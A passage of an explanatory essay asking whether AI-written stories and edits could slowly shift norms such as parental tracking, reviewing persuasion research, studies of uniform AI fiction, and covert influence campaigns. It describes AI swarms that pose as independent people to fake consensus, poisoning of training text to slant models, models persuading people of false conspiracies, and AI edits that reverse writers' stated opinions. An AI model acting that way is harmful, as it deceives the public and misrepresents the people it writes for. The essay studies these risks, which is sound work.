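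*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder for the theory to explain. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. The model changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, so the participants were still open to evidence. But weighing reasons gives little protection when the reasons are invented and the reader can't quickly check them.

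People may also be less vigilant when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. They saw little point in trying to change the mind of something that had no real opinions.

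All these studies involve arguments, but the tracking story contains none. Critics of the limited-effects view can say that people are vigilant about claims, so a reader who would dispute a newspaper column might let a background detail pass. This objection rests mostly on reasoning, and the nearest evidence for it is the parking-garage experiment, in which litter alone influenced drivers. In support of the limited-effects view, Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a chatbot arguing stealthily over eight weeks shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for a single openly persuasive conversation.

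Mercier's theory also suggests an answer to the critics. Readers hardly take in details they don't notice, and they may question details that seem odd. The details they accept without question tend to match what they already believe, so these can change little. For example, a parent who knows that half the neighbours track their children learns almost nothing from a fictional father who tracks his.

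This answer is weaker when people have no settled belief. A story might mention a household AI that listens to family arguments and later reminds everyone to apologise. Many readers would find that plausible without having any view on whether it is normal, so they could accept the detail and learn from it.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Mercier and the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay applied similar thinking to generative AI. *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) argued that fears about AI-written misinformation were exaggerated. Many people feared that AI would produce far more false content, but the paper argued that extra supply would have little effect if demand stayed the same. False content was already plentiful, and most people read little of it because they prefer familiar news outlets. The minority who read a lot usually seek it out, often because they distrust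 institutions, and they already have as much as they want.

They also doubted that better quality or personalisation would make much difference. Anyone who wanted to make a convincing fake could do so before generative AI, and honest publishers can use the same tools to improve their own work. Messages tailored to an individual must still reach that person, and there was little evidence that tailoring made them much more persuasive. Researchers still disagree about whether misinformation causes problems such as mistrust and polarisation or is a symptom of them, according to MediaWell, a research review from the Social Science Research Council.

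Simon restated the argument in September 2026, in an article for the publication Transformer. By then the evidence that AI could persuade people was much stronger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had found that conversations with newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. Simon accepts this kind of result. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, he cites a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with AI shifted opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and he thinks changing a view they already hold is harder still.

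Evidence from the American midterm elections two months later gives him some support. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that when one campaign had a chatbot text voters, only 1.7% replied, and at most a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated adverts, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is much weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that AI's advantage probably doesn't extend to the real world, but stresses that this is hard to know.

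The attention argument applies less well to ambient content. A campaign chatbot has to interest people in a conversation they did not want, whereas a parent who asks for a bedtime story already wants to read it, and the detail about the father's phone is part of the story. AI-written stories could also replace stories by people without anyone reading more than before. Demand limits how much people read, but it doesn't determine details such as what the father does while he cooks. Like the attention argument, this reply is reasoning rather than evidence, and its force depends on how much AI-written text people read. It also concerns only the first of Zaller's steps. In the experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, the adverts changed attitudes very little even though almost everyone paid attention to them.

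### What short studies can miss

Most of these experiments measured the effect of one message, or a few, over days or weeks. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested one extra advert in a campaign that had aired hundreds of thousands, and they note that an entire campaign could matter a great deal if the small effects added up. Kalla and Broockman also say there may be cumulative effects that a single visit would not reveal. Short studies can't rule out slow change, but that isn't evidence that it happens.

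One finding, however, is consistent with slow drift. The adverts worked about as well in battleground states, where people see many more of them, as in the rest of the country. This suggests that adverts keep having an effect even after heavy exposure, though comparing states is an indirect test.

Effects must also last long enough to build on one another, and how long they last varies widely between studies. The effect of television adverts for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, disappeared within a week. About 57% of the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot on an index of immigration attitudes remained after five weeks, but that chatbot argued for a position and people gave it their full attention.

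## The case that AI models' default writing causes drift without a manipulator

A campaign leaflet barely changes its reader's views, and one story probably changes them less. Millions of stories could still matter if they all leaned the same way, and some researchers think AI models will produce such a lean by default. Hundreds of millions of people now draft text with a few models, so the father who checks his phone could appear in many of their stories even if nobody involved has any view about tracking. These stories would be alike because their writers use the same few models, whereas Gerbner's television stories were alike because a few companies made them.

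This can cause drift only if the stories are alike and what they share favours one side of a norm. Researchers have good evidence that the stories are alike but very little about which side they favour.

### How training narrows what a model writes

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of documents. They then post-train it to be a useful assistant, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, such as by rewarding answers that a program can check.

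In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how these stages change fiction. They cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four points and had four versions of one model, OLMo 32B, write the rest. One version had no post-training, and the others had been through one, two or three stages of it. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence.

| Who wrote the ending | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
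|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Model before post-training | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Model after all three stages | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The model was melodramatic before post-training and muted afterwards. Its style also became more uniform, with variation between stories falling from about six times the human level to about half the human level. Li and colleagues cite one possible explanation, that people who judge pairs of answers tend to prefer familiar text, but their own study can't show which training data caused the change.

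Three other model families also became less emotional after post-training. But conflict, surprise and curiosity still made up 33% to 39% of their sentences in the *New Yorker* endings, compared with 41% for human authors and about 20% for OLMo. The tendency seems general, but OLMo may be an extreme case.

Leaving conflict out of stories could itself slant the attitudes they convey. For example, if models tend to omit scenes where a daughter is furious about the tracking app, the father will more often glance at it without anyone objecting. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

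A default can also come from very little data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using only requests such as "Tell me a story". More than half featured a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could look for the source, and they found that only 3.8% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words.

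Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. They have not tested this. Presumably no developer set out to produce more lighthouse keepers, and a habit of treating tracking as routine could arise by accident too.

### What AI-written stories have in common

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) examines 11,800 stories by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt gave only a length and a nationality. In most of the stories, somebody lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their heritage, and fixes this by organising a community event. Norwegian stories add forest spirits and Palestinian ones add olive trees, but the plot hardly changes. Romance is almost absent, and nostalgia and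 reconciliation replace real conflicts. The researchers ran word counts on the whole collection but read closely for only a few countries, so their finding that the stories share a single plot rests partly on a sample.

These stories do lean towards tradition and stability, but that would not obviously make readers more relaxed about monitoring. In one story set in Ghana, young people have forgotten the village's traditions because they are absorbed in their smartphones. Anyone who read many stories like that might become warier of phones, including tracking apps.

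In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared five newer models with human authors. They took 10,272 published short stories, had an AI model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to the five models. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written some of the stories, then answered 304 questions about each story. Gerbner's coders did much the same for television, but most of the questions here were about storytelling technique.

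| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist drives the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |

An ending in which the daughter comes to accept the app would fit this pattern well. AI stories tend to explain their themes, and readers can reject a moral that the narrator states openly. But these stories can still influence readers through details they don't explain. For example, a narrator can explain what two girls learned from their quarrel without commenting on the father's phone.

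D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, measured similarity more directly. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and compared the stories people posted there with stories from ten models. In each comparison, software picked which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third. In a sample of 100 comparisons, its picks matched human judges' picks 82% of the time.

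If every writer's stories were equally varied, each candidate would win about half the time. For most of the models, a second story by the same model won 80% to 90% of its comparisons. When the reference was by a person, another human story won only 30.8%, so a person's story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. This could be because models write near the middle of the human range, which would make their stories closer to most human stories than those stories are to each other.

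Showing models the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible did not make the results much more varied. The new stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories.

### How much of the likeness comes from the prompt

Stories written to the same prompt will have a lot in common whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Jiang and colleagues' earlier claim that models converge on the same answers to open-ended requests. Jiang's team had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look very different. Schaeffer's team instead compared answers that took different ideas from one prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still passed the original threshold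 for high similarity, compared with the 61.2% that Jiang's team had reported for all same-prompt pairs. Some convergence remained, but less than the earlier paper had suggested.

The original paper also had no human answers for comparison, and people have described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that AI had written most of what the crowd workers sent in.

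The objection is weaker against D K and Hatzel's study, in which people and models wrote to the same prompts. In the study by Russell and colleagues, people wrote their stories first and the models worked from summaries of them, so some of the extra variety in the human stories may come from ideas that the summaries left out.

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) reanalysed 51,240 of the AI stories from that study. Stories by two different models were 41% closer, on average, when they came from the same prompt than when they came from different prompts on similar subjects. This shows that the prompt has a large influence on the story, and real users ask for stories about their own dogs, grandmothers and holidays. The reanalysis had no human comparison, so it can't show that models converge more than people would.

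But varied requests may not produce very varied background details. A parent who asks for a story about two girls who quarrel chooses the plot, but probably doesn't say what the father should do in the kitchen. The model fills in whatever the user leaves open, and those details matter most for slow drift.

How much AI narrows what people read depends on what it replaces, because human fiction can be formulaic too. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Hallmark films told much the same story for years before AI, so a viewer who replaced them with AI-written romances might find the stories no more uniform than before. Li and colleagues found that the fully trained model differed much less from amateur fiction than from *The New Yorker*.

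### Whether the findings hold for newer models

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Rettberg and Wigers | gpt-4o-mini |
| Russell and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B at four stages; Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B before and after post-training |
| Hamilton and Mimno | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini, OLMo 7B Thinking |
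| D K and Hatzel | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and six open models |

None of these models was still among the leading ones by December 2026. But the similarity has lasted through several generations, and D K and Hatzel found that the large commercial models were no more varied than the small open ones, so it would be surprising if the similarity had since disappeared.

The themes have been less stable. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that AI stories were uniformly positive and had little tension, and gpt-4o-mini's stories about village festivals fit that description. Yet Russell and colleagues classed the settings of 88% of Gemini 3 Flash's stories as bleak and oppressive. The prompts differed, which may explain part of the contrast. But if default themes change every time a company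 releases a new model, their effects on readers could partly cancel out over the years.

### Likeness is not direction

Similar stories don't necessarily push readers in any direction. Suppose human authors wrote the earlier mix of 60 routine scenes and 40 angry daughters, for a net push of 20 stories. A model that always chose the most common version would write 100 routine scenes, and the net push would be five times as large even though the model had added no opinion of its own. If it instead always chose something in between, such as a daughter who rolls her eyes, the net push might fall to almost nothing. The default may also have little to do with what human authors usually write, as the lighthouse keepers suggest.

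Only a count of the relevant scenes could settle this, and no published study appears to have done one for surveillance or privacy in AI-written stories. Researchers have concentrated on how stories portray groups of people. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), for example, examines ageism, and *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examines gender in animal stories. The second paper also describes a study by Spillner, in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women in some stereotypically male jobs as well as in stereotypically female ones, perhaps because developers had tried to avoid bias. If so, a slant in a model's stories can come from developers' corrections as well as from the training text.

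*Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023) is the closest work on how AI-written stories portray AI. It compares human and GPT stories based on the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who fell in love with his statue. Because these stories are about artificial beings, the comparison can't show how often a helpful household AI appears in the background of a story about something else.

There is evidence that models favour AI outside fiction. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most of the recommendation lists and usually came first when it did. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. A model that overrates AI in career advice may also write flattering AI characters, but nobody has shown that it does.

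### Six beliefs about the web

If AI-written text changes what people encounter, the change should show up beyond fiction. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses 33 monthly samples of new web pages from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025. It uses a detector to estimate how much of each sample AI had written or helped to write, then checks whether six other measures rose or fell with that share.

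| Expected change as AI text increases | Correlation | p-value | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages become more similar in meaning | 0.47 | 0.004 | Yes |
| False statements become more common | −0.19 | 0.27 | No |
| Tone becomes more positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Pages contain fewer links to other sites | −0.12 | 0.48 | No |
| Text becomes longer with less content | −0.02 | 0.89 | No |
| Writing styles become more alike | 0.24 | 0.17 | No |

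Pages that the detector attributed wholly or partly to AI were much more positive in tone, with an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. The AI pages were also more similar to each other in meaning, but this difference was much smaller in absolute terms. Their average similarity was 0.070, compared with 0.053 among the other pages, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, so two random AI pages still have almost nothing in common.

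In a survey by the same team, 83% of American adults agreed that distinct writing styles were disappearing. The web data neither confirmed this nor ruled it out. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss of variety.

Even the two supported results don't establish cause. AI text increased throughout the period, so anything else that increased steadily would correlate with it. Businesses may also use AI mostly for the kinds of pages that were always cheerful, such as advertisements. Dolezal and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to economic incentives rather than coordinated intent, and suggest that uniform, cheerful text could "quietly pacify or homogenize public attitudes". They did not measure whether attitudes changed.

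### When AI rewrites people's opinions

Default writing could affect a norm through editing as well as through stories. People also learn what others approve of by reading what those others write, and AI now edits much of that writing.

For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions.

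On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. It also made them seem more alike on most measures. All three models changed readers' impressions in broadly the same ways. In a follow-up study, warning writers about these distortions had no reliable effect on how much they edited or which version they preferred.

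Suppose a mother writes on a neighbourhood forum that she tracks her son but hates doing it, and an AI tool turns this into a calm paragraph about peace of mind. Her attitude has not changed, but her neighbours now think one more parent approves of tracking. If this happens often enough, their sense of what other parents approve of (the injunctive norm) drifts away from what parents really think, and some of them may then change their behaviour to match it.

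The British results don't imply a shift towards one side, though. If supporters seem more supportive and opponents more opposed, readers may see a more divided public with the same average view. The loss of anger could matter more for monitoring, because complaints would sound milder even when the writer's position was clear.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a different distortion when they asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The result depends on 27 people who chose to rely heavily on the model and who may have had weaker opinions to begin with. It is also possible that models sharpen an opinion when the writer supplies one and hedge when the writer doesn't.

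The same researchers had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models' edits changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and moved the essays in a common direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready. After a model's grammar edit, the essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues present this as an example of edits that make essays more neutral or positive about the technology. It is the closest evidence so far of AI shifting what people appear to think about a technology, but one example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

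### A culture with fewer human authors

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss cultural drift as part of a broader argument about economies, states and cultures. They think these systems have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to keep them going. People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human work and thinking. If machines become more competitive than people in most roles, including art and companionship, both kinds of influence weaken. Culture could then move away from what people want even if no AI system sought power.

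In the tracking story, implicit influence might come from a novelist who remembers being fifteen and gives the daughter an angry speech because she once wanted to make it herself. A model can write the same speech, but if models wrote more of these stories, fewer would be written by someone who minds being watched.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the systems affect one another. A company that profits from tracking could spend its earnings on shaping public opinion, which could bring it more customers. People who tried to resist through culture would face economic pressure against their efforts.

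Readers can choose to abandon stories that bore or offend them, but this protects them less against details they hardly notice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a serious problem for predictions about whole economies, but a less serious one for fiction, because existing models can already write readable stories in any quantity.

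A harder problem is telling harmful drift from an ordinary change of mind. Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree it satisfies what people want. By that definition, a culture that led parents to want tracking and then supplied it would count as aligned. To call the change harmful, a critic would need another standard, such as whether parents would still endorse their new view if they knew how they came to hold it.

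## The case that a hidden operator could shift norms, and what past campaigns did

Nobody has established which way AI models' default writing leans on questions such as parental tracking, but a hidden operator could choose a direction and have its models write that way. Governments had people doing this kind of work by hand long before language models could, and much of what those people posted was bland. Their campaigns show that a hidden operator can publish unremarkable content on a huge scale. Researchers have not found that this content changed opinions, but they have tested only a few outcomes, most of them partisan.

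### Fabricated agreement

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could make covert campaigns far more effective. Their article in the journal *Science* defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and remember what they have done.
2. They work towards shared goals but vary their tone and content.
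3. They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
4. They need very little human supervision.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to catch. A swarm could instead place agents in many communities, each expressing the same view in its own words and liking the others' posts. Readers would then see agreement among people who seemed unconnected. Schroeder and colleagues call this a synthetic consensus, and they think it would work because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to believe more than to evidence.

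The deception depends on the accounts appearing independent. Twenty parents who separately mention that they track their children give a reader twenty pieces of evidence about what parents do. If one operator runs all twenty accounts, the posts provide no such evidence, but the reader can't tell the difference.

A swarm could also avoid a weakness of fiction, because people reading its posts would not know that a character was made up. Suppose an account has posed as a mother on a neighbourhood forum for two years, chatting about recipes and school buses. One day she mentions that the app showed her son had missed his bus, so she went to fetch him. She makes no argument, and her neighbours take her for a real parent.

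Simple arithmetic shows how many fake posts this would take. Suppose a share *p* of real posts approve of tracking, and a fraction *s* of all posts are fakes that approve of it too. A reader who gives every post equal weight will see this level of approval:

apparent approval = *p*(1 − *s*) + *s*

If a fraction *s* of posts are fake and all express approval, and a fraction *p* of real people approve, apparent approval exceeds the true figure by *s*(1 − *p*). If real parents are evenly split and 8 of the 20 posts on a forum are fake, apparent approval rises from 50% to 70%. If only one post in a hundred is fake, it rises to 50.5%. An operator therefore needs to produce a large share of what people read on a subject, which is much easier on a quiet forum than in a national election.

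Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", and they expect growing scepticism about unverified content to offset some of them. A second article with some of the same authors, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and predicts that people working with AI tools will be the more immediate problem.

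Learning from feedback may also help a swarm less with slow drift than with other aims. Schroeder and colleagues imagine agents that run millions of small tests and spread whichever version of a message does best. Likes and replies arrive within minutes, but a change in what parents consider normal could take years, and no agent could see it in the response to a single post. The same article says that posts that provoke outrage or fear tend to spread best, so an operator that optimised for likes would probably end up with those instead of passing mentions of a tracking app.

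### China's pro-government posts

Chinese internet users call people who secretly post on the government's behalf the "50c party", after a rumour that each post earns its writer half a yuan, or about eight American cents. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that these people hardly argued at all, though journalists and academics had mostly believed that they argued with the government's critics.

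The evidence came from emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014 from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in south-east China. Government staff had sent the office copies of their posts to show that they had done their work, and King and colleagues extracted 43,757 of these posts. More than 200 government agencies had contributed 99.3% of them. The researchers found no sign that anyone was paid per post.

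About 80% of the posts were what the researchers called cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and tributes to people who had died for China. Another 14% offered praise or suggestions without disputing anything. In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. The researchers then looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties. Of those accounts' posts, 64% were cheerleading and 4% were argument.

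The timing suggests the purpose was distraction. Posts came in bursts, often around events that might lead to protests. On the day Zhanggong's office circulated posts about riots in Xinjiang, it also reported creating hundreds of its own posts on subjects such as local economic development.

King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government produced 448 million posts in 2013. The figure is rough because they scaled it up from one district, Zhanggong, in several steps. Applying Zhanggong's rate per internet user directly to all of China's users would give about 328 million.

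Even 448 million posts were a small part of Chinese social media. About 212 million of them went to commercial sites, which carried roughly 80 billion posts that year. The paper gives the ratio on those sites as one in 178, but that matches a count using all 448 million posts, and the 212 million alone come to about one in 380. If those 212 million had been spread evenly, and had all approved of something that half of real users approved of, apparent approval would have risen by about 0.13 percentage points. Posting in bursts would have raised the fake share of posts considerably for a day or two, but slow drift would require a high share for years.

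The content of these posts is the nearest precedent for shifting attitudes with large amounts of text that doesn't argue. But the posts praised the state openly, whereas the tracking story includes the father's phone without comment. The posts were also meant to distract people, which succeeds as soon as people talk about something else, even if nobody's attitude changes. King and colleagues could not measure how well the posts distracted people and did not test whether years of cheerleading made readers more patriotic.

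The Chinese government can also censor discussions that it fears will lead to protest, which a foreign operator or a company can't do. But covert posting at home also happens outside one-party states. South Korea's intelligence service did it before the country's 2012 presidential election.

### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, ran thousands of social media accounts, many posing as American. In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) read the tweets its English-language accounts posted from June 2015 to December 2017 and sorted 1,133 accounts into five types.

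| Type of account | Accounts | Tweets | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning partisans | 617 | 663,740 | 36% |
| Left-leaning partisans | 230 | 405,549 | 22% |
| News feeds, mostly local | 54 | 567,846 | 30% |
| Players of hashtag word games | 110 | 216,895 | 12% |
| Spreaders of an invented food-poisoning scare | 122 | 10,161 | 0.5% |

The news feeds were fewer than 5% of the accounts but sent 30% of the tweets. Most had names such as @KansasDailyNews and linked to real regional outlets. One of their stories was about a Kansas sheriff getting calls about the welfare of some horses. The word-game accounts completed hashtags such as #ThingsILearnedFromCartoons, and many of their jokes had nothing to do with politics.

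These two types together sent about 42% of the tweets, but that is not an exact measure of how much was unremarkable, because some of their tweets were political and many from the partisan accounts were not. Cirone and Hobbs (2022), in *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, found that the left-leaning accounts posted large amounts of entertainment and sport. These accounts moved further from politics as the 2016 election approached, while the right-leaning ones became more political. Cirone and Hobbs suggest that the IRA may have been distracting liberal voters in the way that authoritarian governments distract their own citizens, although they accept there could be other reasons.

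The links that the accounts shared were similarly tame. Bonneau, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *What's the strategy of Russia's Internet trolls?*, examined about 209,000 links from 2016. Of these, 30% went to local and regional news sites and only 6% to sites known for junk news. Just 1.9% of the links that politically engaged American users shared went to local news.

Bonneau and colleagues offer several explanations for the IRA's use of local news. Americans tend to trust it, so the IRA may have used it to seem credible. The IRA may also have been building "sleeper accounts" that would look reliable when it needed them later. Or it may have picked real stories, such as crime reports, that would confirm partisan prejudices. The targeting was not very sophisticated, since much of the local news came from California, Kansas and Missouri, none of which was a swing state.

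A later account shows how bland content could win an audience. In August 2019, a tweet by @IamTyraJackson about a former American football player who builds houses for single mothers received almost 290,000 likes. Warren and Linvill believed that the IRA's successors ran the account. This account and others they linked to it also posted about racism and sexism, and attacked moderate politicians such as Joe Biden.

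In this case the heart-warming tweet was probably meant to attract an audience for the divisive ones. An operator that wanted slow drift would need the bland content itself to change minds, and that doesn't seem to have been the purpose of the IRA's posts about horses or houses for single mothers.

### What the Russian accounts did to opinion

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen an IRA post in the eight months before the 2016 election. They surveyed 1,496 Americans during the campaign and collected the posts from every account these people followed. Exposure to IRA posts was concentrated in a small group, with 1% of respondents accounting for 70% of it and 10% accounting for 98%.

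In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent's feed contained no IRA posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

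Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure changed their views more between April and October. They asked about eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, and about how far apart the candidates seemed. The estimated associations were about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for the perceived gap between candidates, and the number of statistically significant results was no higher than expected by chance. Exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

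This is good evidence that the IRA's tweets did not transform the election, but weaker evidence about small effects. For all but one of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out an association larger than 0.2 SD, but a shift of 0.1 SD could have gone undetected. Even the difference in belief between the heavier- and lighter-viewing halves of a television audience, as estimated from cultivation surveys, is slightly less than 0.2 SD.

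Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, found a similar result with a different sample. In October and November 2017, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The six outcomes covered hostility to the other party, ideology and which political accounts people followed. None changed significantly among people who interacted with IRA accounts between the surveys.

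Only 44 people in the main analysis had interacted with IRA accounts, compared with 1,106 who had not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 SD. The researchers also tracked one question about ideology over a longer period, from as early as February 2016 to as late as April 2018. That analysis had 213 people in the exposed group, so the margin would be about 0.15 SD, and it still found no effect. Interactions with IRA accounts made up only 0.1% of the exposed people's Twitter activity, so a large effect would have been surprising.

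Neither study assigned exposure at random, so a hidden difference between exposed and unexposed people could have masked an effect or created one. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a contrary result from a working paper, in which Twitter users changed their behaviour significantly after IRA accounts contacted them. The working paper measured how often people tweeted and in what tone, and it describes its findings as correlational.

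Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from Americans' belief that it had worked, which could have damaged trust in elections. A swarm might have a similar effect if people learned of it. Parents who thought fake accounts filled their forum might stop believing posts by real parents on either side.

Schroeder and colleagues attribute some of the IRA's limits to its dependence on human workers, who are expensive and slow to try new approaches. AI would help with volume, since posts from news media and politicians outnumbered the IRA's by about 35 to 1 in the average feed. But most people who saw IRA posts saw them because an ordinary user they followed had retweeted them, which depends on real people finding a post worth sharing. They did share the story of the football player and his houses, but few would share a stranger's remark about a missed bus.

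### Campaigns that use AI

The documented uses of AI are more modest than a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, they direct a set of distinct AI personas. At the third, agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which remains speculative, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

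One state-backed campaign that began using AI to write articles shows what the lowest level can achieve. According to the same paper, Wack and colleagues reported in 2025 that the campaign published more after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This supports the claim that AI makes propaganda easier to produce without making it noticeably worse. It doesn't show that attitudes shifted, because readers can find an article credible without changing their minds.

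A 2024 report identified a domestic pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X, formerly Twitter. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think the most immediate risk in African states affected by conflict may come from domestic governments and their challengers, although foreign interference gets more attention. The same may be true of norms about monitoring, because a government that wants to watch its own citizens has more to gain from their acceptance of surveillance than a foreign rival does.

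Companies could run such campaigns too. Schroeder and colleagues describe a market in which private sellers offer everything from fake popularity to coordinated influence operations, at remarkably low prices. A firm that makes tracking apps could hire one of these sellers. It might not need a large AI company's services, because small models that run on ordinary computers can write short political messages in the voice of an assigned character. Researchers have shown this in experiments but have not tested the models in a real campaign.

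The most relevant case for AI-written stories may be the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites that duplicates articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and attract few visitors, so Schroeder and colleagues infer that they exist mainly for the software that gathers training text for AI models. If the method works, popular AI models would repeat the operator's views to their own users, so the operator wouldn't need to attract readers to the sites.

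Some evidence suggests that a hidden operator could shift norms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes research by Waight and colleagues (2026), who found media coordinated by the Chinese state in collections of training text. When they trained open models on more of this material, the models became more favourable to Chinese institutions and leaders. This is one way for an operator's choice to become a model's default. But Waight and colleagues measured a change in models, not in readers, and favourability towards institutions is very different from small details in a story, such as what a fictional father does while he cooks.

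### The Reddit experiment

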